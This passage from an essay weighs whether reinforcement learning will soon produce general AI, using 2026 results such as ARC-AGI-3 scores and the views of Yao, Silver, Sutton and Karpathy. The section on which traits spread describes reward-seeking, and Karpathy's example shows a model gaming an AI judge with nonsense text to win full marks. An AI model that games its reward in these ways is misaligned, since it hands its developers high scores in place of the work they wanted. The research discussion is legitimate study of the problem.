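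The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of a run and accurately predicted the result after 100,000 processor-hours. Many design choices affected only how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling. Others changed the ceiling itself, so a method that looked better in a short run could be worse in a long one. A larger model had a higher ceiling and outperformed a smaller one while using a sixth as much computing for RL.

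This reliability was a big change from deep RL in 2018, when the random seed could decide whether a run worked. But each curve describes one model trained on one set of problems, so it cannot predict the effect of adding new kinds of task. Some ceiling is also inevitable because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* He estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that raising the model's AIME score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much thinking per problem, or about 10,000 times as much RL. He calculated that RL would need roughly a million times as much computing to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times as much pretraining.

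Ord argued that the early gains had been cheap because RL started as a tiny part of the total cost, so a company could use ten times as much with little effect on that total. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, as xAI indicated it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase makes the whole project several times more expensive.

His estimate relies on charts from one company and a single exam, and assumes that methods stay the same. Language models improved very quickly in the year after he wrote, so his calculation was a poor guide to the speed of progress. This does not refute it, since companies may have found better methods or more useful tasks.

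### Mathematics and research in 2026

The most impressive results have been in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI systems also make mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts it had released in October because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

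In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model's abilities to a combination of pretraining, RL and alignment work. The results therefore don't show how much RL contributed.

AI agents also do a growing share of AI research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often its agents finished the research tasks handed to them without human help. The Rundown AI gives the figures:

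| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents, so part of the increase may come from better delegation. In interviews, they still criticised the agents' judgement about research, and said people had come up with the ideas sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights about pretraining.

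The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Verifiable rewards are easiest to write for clearly defined tasks, and progress on research with vaguer goals may be slower.

### ARC-AGI-3

Proofs and programs are familiar tasks for a language model. ARC-AGI-3 directly tests performance in unfamiliar environments, where the agents of 2016 to 2022 had struggled. Chollet (2026) introduced it in March as a set of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and plan how to win. The games use no language or specialised knowledge, so a model cannot rely on having read about them.

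People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what an action did but misinterpreted how the game worked.

Scores rose sharply within months. The table gives results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's setup also carries over the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

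| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

News reports often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different setups. GPT-5.6 had also done much better when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. It then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had completed more than the first level in the standard setup. Part of the apparent leap therefore came from memory. But the models had also improved a great deal, since the score in the standard setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

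GPT-6 Astra also learned the games from very little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who completed each level. With the provider's setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra had already undergone an immense amount of training, but unlike the Atari agents of 2018, it needed no further training to learn a new game.

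Astra's notes help explain its success. It used its own compact shorthand to record each game's rules, the positions of objects and its plans for the next moves. When it could also run code, it wrote tools for particular games. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

This is the strongest evidence so far for general agents, because a single model learned many unfamiliar games without practicing on them beforehand or receiving a designer's reward at each step. ARC Prize still does not consider it proof of AGI. The games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Some have also been public since the launch, so companies could have trained their models on similar games, and we cannot tell from the scores whether they did. ARC Prize plans to release a harder test in early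 2027, which Faisal says will require new ideas rather than known ones.

### Computers and office work

Progress on ordinary software has been more gradual. OSWorld, a test from 2024, has agents use a screen, mouse and keyboard to do tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best AI system at the time completed 12%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61% on a corrected version in September 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75% in March 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has since set a new record for using computers and web browsers.

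Unlike the agents OpenAI trained with Universe in 2016, a language model can read the labels on buttons and has a good idea of what the buttons do, so it succeeds often enough for RL to improve it. This also helps in long games. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, finished the adventure game *Pokémon FireRed*.

Tests with a fixed goal and an automatic check can still overstate how useful an agent would be at work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

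### Which traits spread

Experiments with CoinRun and XLand had shown that more varied training produces skills that work in more situations. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a mathematical framework for why traits spread during RL. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Some of these are undesirable, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does it, whether or not the developers wanted it.

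If a model trains on a million attempts divided equally among 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one environment can be reinforced in 100,000 of them. With 1,000 environments, that number falls to 1,000. A habit that helps in every environment, such as planning carefully or working out how the checker awards points, can be reinforced in all million attempts in both cases.

*Physics of RL* explores a related toy model in which an AI can earn rewards either by thinking about the reward or by behaving well without thinking about it. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety needed for it to dominate by roughly the same factor. The essay presents this as a hypothesis about real training. If it is right, the variety that developers need for general agents will also make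 reward-seeking more likely, unless their checks reward only what they want.

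## What the record implies for the present argument

The argument that reinforcement learning will soon produce general AI has returned, with language models in place of agents that start from random weights. It has three premises:

1. Self-play took Go programs far past the best human players.
2. Language models now also learn from their own attempts, with rewards from automatic checks.
3. The method that worked in Go will work for most tasks that a language model can attempt.

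If all three hold, more RL will take language models past human level in most kinds of work. The conclusion that this will happen soon also requires a claim about the speed of progress.

The statements about Go and about current training are both true, but the two kinds of training differ. AlphaGo Zero's search corrected every move, and its opponent improved as fast as it did. A language model usually receives one reward at the end of a long attempt, and its developers have to keep finding problems of the right difficulty, but it has a head start from imitation. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Jason Wei writes that a model usually learns by imitation until it sometimes succeeds, and then learns best from its own attempts because its strengths differ from those of people. The claim that the method will carry over to most tasks is the weakest premise, as the claim about transfer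 was in 2017.

Some forecasts expect rapid progress because they expect AI to speed up AI research. As jefftk (2026) notes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better ones, to start in 2027. The group was responding to recent progress in automating AI research. On this view, RL only has to make models good enough at programming and research to invent whatever else is missing, rather than succeed directly at every job.

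How much the failure of the 2017 plan counts against all this depends on why it failed, and researchers have given three different explanations.

### A missing prior

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the most optimistic explanation in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides RL into an algorithm, an environment and a prior, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. For decades, researchers concentrated on algorithms and started nearly every experiment from scratch. OpenAI paid more attention to environments, with Universe and World of Bits, but its agents' skills did not transfer between domains. Yao concludes that the prior was missing, that language pretraining has supplied it, and that the algorithm may matter least of the three.

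If Yao is right, the failure of Universe is weak evidence about current agents. But pretraining alone was not enough in his own work. In 2019 he trained an agent built on a language model to play text adventures. It needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game and was no better at the next one. He realised that people do much better at a new game because they can think before they act. A player who reads that a dungeon is dangerous may work out that they need a weapon and that a locked chest probably holds one. Yao therefore let the agent write down such thoughts, and he treated each thought as an action.

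In theory, letting an agent choose thoughts as well as actions should make learning harder. Suppose an agent has to pick one of two boxes, and one of them contains $1 million. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average. With 1,000 boxes and one prize, it is worth $1,000. Thoughts are like an unlimited supply of empty boxes, because they change nothing in the environment. But a pretrained model does not choose its thoughts at random. It has learned from an enormous amount of human reasoning, so it tends to pick thoughts that lead towards the prize. Yao admits he cannot fully explain why this works so well.

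OpenAI's Minecraft experiment, in which only a pretrained agent found diamonds, supports Yao's argument. His claim that RL "finally generalizes" also looks stronger now than when he made it in April 2025, because GPT-6 Astra has since learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without further training.

Yao's explanation accounts for the old failure only if nothing else important was missing, and he points to two gaps between tests and real work. In most tests, an agent works alone until it finishes, but real work involves other people along the way. Tests also treat every task as independent. A software engineer at Google gets faster as she learns the company's code, while an agent that fixes many problems in the same code gains no such familiarity. Yao thought these differences might explain why AI had done well on so many exams but changed the economy so little, a discrepancy he called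 the most important problem in AI.

### Experience in place of human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL, see human data as a temporary aid. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes three periods. In the "era of simulation", RL agents mastered games. In the "era of human data", language models became far more general but lost AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for themselves. In the "era of experience", which Silver and Sutton think is about to begin, agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

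"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that human data limits how capable an agent can become. Developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, and no text contains a theorem that nobody has found. An agent trained on the human reasoning of 300 years ago might have explained physics in Newton's terms, but it would have needed experiments to go further. DeepMind's AlphaProof generated most of its training proofs itself. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then used reinforcement learning to generate 100 million more by practicing with a proof-checking program.

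Outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton want to replace expert opinion with "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's results. An expert can rate a cake recipe by reading it, but an agent trained on such ratings will never get credit for a recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. A person who has eaten the cake gives a grounded reward. For a goal such as "improve my fitness", a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into one reward, and the user's reports of satisfaction would correct the network when it rewarded the wrong thing.

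Silver and Sutton concede that earlier RL agents never moved from simulation, where problems are closed and rewards are exact, to open-ended reality. They think this is now possible because agents can operate a computer as people do and RL has begun to work on open-ended reasoning.

A grounded reward can still be the wrong one. The boat-racing agent that circled for power-ups also got its points from the environment, and user feedback helps only if the user notices the problem. Many real results also arrive slowly. Suppose an AI tutor gets its reward from an exam every three months. With a million students, it would collect four million results a year, almost as many as the games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, but it could change its teaching and see the effect only four times a year. At that pace, the 10,400 rounds of attempts and updates in R1-Zero's training would take 2,600 years. Weekly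 quizzes would be quicker, but someone would have to make sure they measured the right thing. Silver and Sutton give drug trials as an example of such delays, which they call a possible "natural brake" on self-improving AI.

Silver and Sutton write that a little human data may support a lot of autonomous learning, so their essay does not require agents to learn from scratch. AlphaProof, for example, started from human proofs. The record supports this moderate claim well, from AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master to the growth of RL on top of language models. It gives much less support to the idea that agents need no human data, since AlphaStar did very badly when it trained without human games.

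### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver is now betting on the stronger version. He left DeepMind and became a director of a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, the largest seed round in European history. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026).

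Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reported in September that Silver had hired three colleagues from AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar and will do the same at Ineffable. In 2025 Oh was one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. Kahn takes Oh's hiring as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research.

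Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, the venture capital firm that co-led Ineffable Intelligence's funding round, describe the company's plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they say that AlphaGo's Elo rating rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 when DeepMind removed the human games. That overstates the benefit, because a fairer comparison, with AlphaGo Master, gives a lead of about 360 points. Huang and Lin also call the timeline uncertain and the bet contrarian, so even the company's backers do not promise results soon.

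They write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", so someone has to build that world. Like the hide-and-seek agents, it will develop only the abilities that its world makes useful.

Sutton's own company, Oak Lab, rejects worlds of this kind. He and Khurram Javed, his former student, left John Carmack's Keen Technologies in 2026 to start it in Toronto. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they explain their "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate, so it has to keep learning wherever it is. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat. To create artificial training data for it, engineers would first have to know how such a drone should fly. Huang objects that some self-driving car companies train mostly in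 simulation. Javed replies that large teams of engineers kept correcting those simulators whenever the cars behaved differently on the road, and he wants the agent to make such corrections itself.

An agent that keeps learning has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys older knowledge. Oak Lab proposes giving every weight in the network its own learned step size, which determines how far one example can move that weight. If two weights receive the same correction but have step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, the first moves 1,000 times as far, so the second can preserve what it has stored. Oak Lab also proposes continually adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with.

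The lab's long-term goal is a model with a trillion weights that learns continually on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology but might become possible in five to ten years. He accepts pretraining but objects to models that stop learning when people start to use them. Sutton agrees that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

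Sutton's views therefore don't support the argument that more RL on current models will soon be enough. According to the 2025 essay, today's technology is a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms. By mid-2026 he was calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and saying it needed fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He may be too harsh. He told Huang and Lin that nobody had yet built a system that learns a model of its world and plans with it, but MuZero did that in 2019. Javed narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the agent has discovered itself.

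### Overreach again

The pessimistic explanation is that RL works where attempts are easy to repeat and a program can check the result, and researchers keep making the mistake of expecting it to work just as well elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy made the most informed case for this view in his October 2025 interview with Patel, partly because he had worked on Universe and was criticising himself. He called the years of RL on games a "misstep". He had always doubted that games would lead to an agent that could do work like an accountant's.

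Karpathy accepted that RL on top of pretraining works better than imitation alone, but he still called it "terrible" because of the credit assignment problem. He argued that training also reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt, whereas people review what they did and keep the good parts.

Developers could instead reward each step, but then they need a judge for unfinished work, and many use another language model. Karpathy described one such attempt, in which a model learning to solve mathematics problems suddenly began to receive perfect rewards. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training had not included such text, and it gave the solutions full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but there will always be others. Karpathy guessed that training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or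 1,000. If so, RL will have trouble wherever no exact check exists, which includes most office work.

He told Patel that agents would need about a decade to work like an employee or intern, an estimate he based on intuition from 15 years of watching predictions. For programming, the estimate held for only two months. Fortune (2026) reports that in December 2025 he went from writing 80% of his code himself to leaving 80% of it to agents, and that by March he had typed hardly any code since. The Decoder reports his view that agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence". Other sceptics had worse timing. Cal Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* quotes Gary Marcus's view that agents built on language models would never deliver what companies had promised.

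Karpathy's reversal counts against his date more than his reasoning, since a computer can run and test code. ARC-AGI-3 is harder for him to explain, because he had said that agents were not very good at things the internet does not cover, and within a year they were learning wordless games that were new to them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin's more cautious position fits the evidence from 2026 better. He finds the recent progress impressive but less decisive than it first looks, because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

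### Which conditions hold where

AlphaZero succeeded under unusually good conditions. The table shows how far other fields share those conditions as of December 2026. The last row covers human data, which AlphaZero did not need but language models do.

| Condition | Go | Programming | Computer use | Robotics | Long, open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, cheap attempts | Yes | Mostly | On copies of software | Only in simulation | No |
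| The agent can undo an action and try another | Yes | Yes | On copies, but not after sending a payment | Only in simulation | Rarely |
| Practice matches the real task | Exactly | Closely | Partly, since websites and people change | Well for walking, poorly for handling objects | Poorly |
| A program can check success | Exactly | Tests catch many errors, but not poor design | For tasks with a fixed goal | For some single tasks | Only for parts of the work |
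| Short episodes | Minutes | Minutes to days | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes | Weeks to years |
| Difficulty rises with skill | Automatically | Developers choose the problems | Developers choose the tasks | Easy for terrain, hard for household objects | Nobody has a general method |
| Human data for a head start | Not needed | Plenty | A fair amount | Little | Many finished products, few records of how people made them |

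Programming meets most of the conditions and also has plenty of human data, so all three explanations predict success there. We therefore cannot use the rapid progress of coding agents to determine which explanation is right.

Computer use supports Yao's argument best. The agents of 2016 and those of 2026 face the same kind of screen, and the biggest difference between them is what they know at the start. The comparison is inexact because developers have also had ten years to build better practice tasks. His argument fits walking robots least well. ANYmal learned to cross mountains with no human data because its simulator was good enough and its reward was simple. A prior is evidently not essential where the other conditions hold, as Silver and Sutton would expect.

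Robots that handle objects lack nearly all the conditions. They also show a limit to Yao's explanation, because the leading ones still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens even though they start from models pretrained on images and text. Practice on physical robots is too slow to make up for this easily.

Long, open-ended work is the best test of the competing explanations, because models are trained on a great deal of text about it but cannot practise it easily or check the results exactly. Agents should keep improving at it if a good prior and the ability to reason are enough, and stall if exact checks are essential. So far they have not stalled, since OpenAI's agents finished far more of the longer research tasks in October 2026 than in March. But the models that Epoch AI tried on its staff's work still fell short of what it expects of an employee.

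The overreach explanation also assumes that the table is fixed, but it may change. Coding agents can do some of the design work that held back XLand, such as writing simulators, practice tasks and tests. Javed asked Sequoia Capital's hosts who would generate artificial data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday. That was a strong objection when only people could do the job, but it weakens as agents do more of it. Automated AI research could speed this up further. Some obstacles would remain, because agents can write bad tests as easily as people can, and programming can't shorten an exam that takes three months.

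### How much one failed forecast can weigh

It is tempting to reason that experts expected general agents from RL in 2017, were wrong, and are probably wrong again. Bayes' rule shows how far this reasoning can go:

new odds = old odds × P(the 2017 plan fails, if the present argument is right) / P(the 2017 plan fails, if it is wrong)

If someone gives the present argument a 50% chance of being right, the old odds are 1 to 1. If the argument is wrong, the 2017 plan was almost certain to fail, say with 98% probability. If the argument is right, and Yao is right about the missing prior, the plan would probably still have failed, say with 90% probability. The ratio of 90% to 98% is 0.92, so the chance that the argument is right falls only from 50% to 48%. Someone who thinks the two attempts are very similar would expect the 2017 plan to have had a fair chance of success if the present argument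 is right. If they put the plan's probability of failure at 50% instead of 90%, that chance falls to 34%.

The numbers are made up, but they show that the old failure's strength as evidence depends almost entirely on how similar the two attempts are. People who disagree about the similarity will draw different lessons from the same history.

The evidence is also weaker because the forecasts were picked out in hindsight. The 2017 forecasts attract attention because the plan behind them failed and a lawsuit made the emails public. Someone who started instead from Branwen's 2020 essay on scaling, or from Brooks's dismissal of GPT-3 a few months later, could conclude that sceptics keep being wrong. The many predictions by OpenAI's leaders do not count as separate failures, because the same few people made them from the same theory.

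By 2026, AI had done most of what the forecasts described, so they did not fail completely. If general AI arrives by the end of 2027, Sutskever's fastest schedule will have been two and a half to four and a half years too early, a much smaller error than the 25 years by which experts misjudged the Putnam contest. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about the method and still roughly right about what is coming, as long as many people are working on the problem and some of them try other methods.

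The details of the 2017 plan are more useful than its overall failure. In one field after another, RL from scratch did well in simulators and poorly outside them. Many experiments by several groups support this pattern, so the present argument's predictions are most likely to come true late on tasks outside simulators.

### Evidence that would favour one explanation

Several results could settle more of the disagreement over the next few years:

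- **Learning without human data.** If Ineffable's agent leaves its simulated world and learns ordinary software or a new language faster than a pretrained model does, Silver's bet will have paid off. If it excels only inside that world, it will have repeated XLand on a larger scale.
- **Short tasks and long ones.** If models that practise on short, checkable tasks improve just as fast at month-long projects that people judge, Yao's explanation gains. If test scores keep rising while results on real staff work stay flat, the overreach explanation gains.
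- **Training against a judge.** Karpathy's guess was that a judge model stops being useful well before 100 steps. Thousands of steps that people still agree were improvements would remove his main objection to RL on tasks without exact checks.
- **Familiarity with a job.** Sutton thinks real expertise requires weights that keep changing. GPT-6 Astra adapted to new games with notes alone. If notes also let an agent get steadily better at one job over a year, Oak Lab's approach will be less necessary than he believes.
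- **Unfamiliar kitchens.** A robot that could cook in a stranger's home after pretraining on video would support Yao, and one that got there mainly through its own practice would support Silver and Sutton. If robots still need new demonstrations for each appliance several years from now, they will be the clearest case of a method that stops where cheap attempts and exact checks end.
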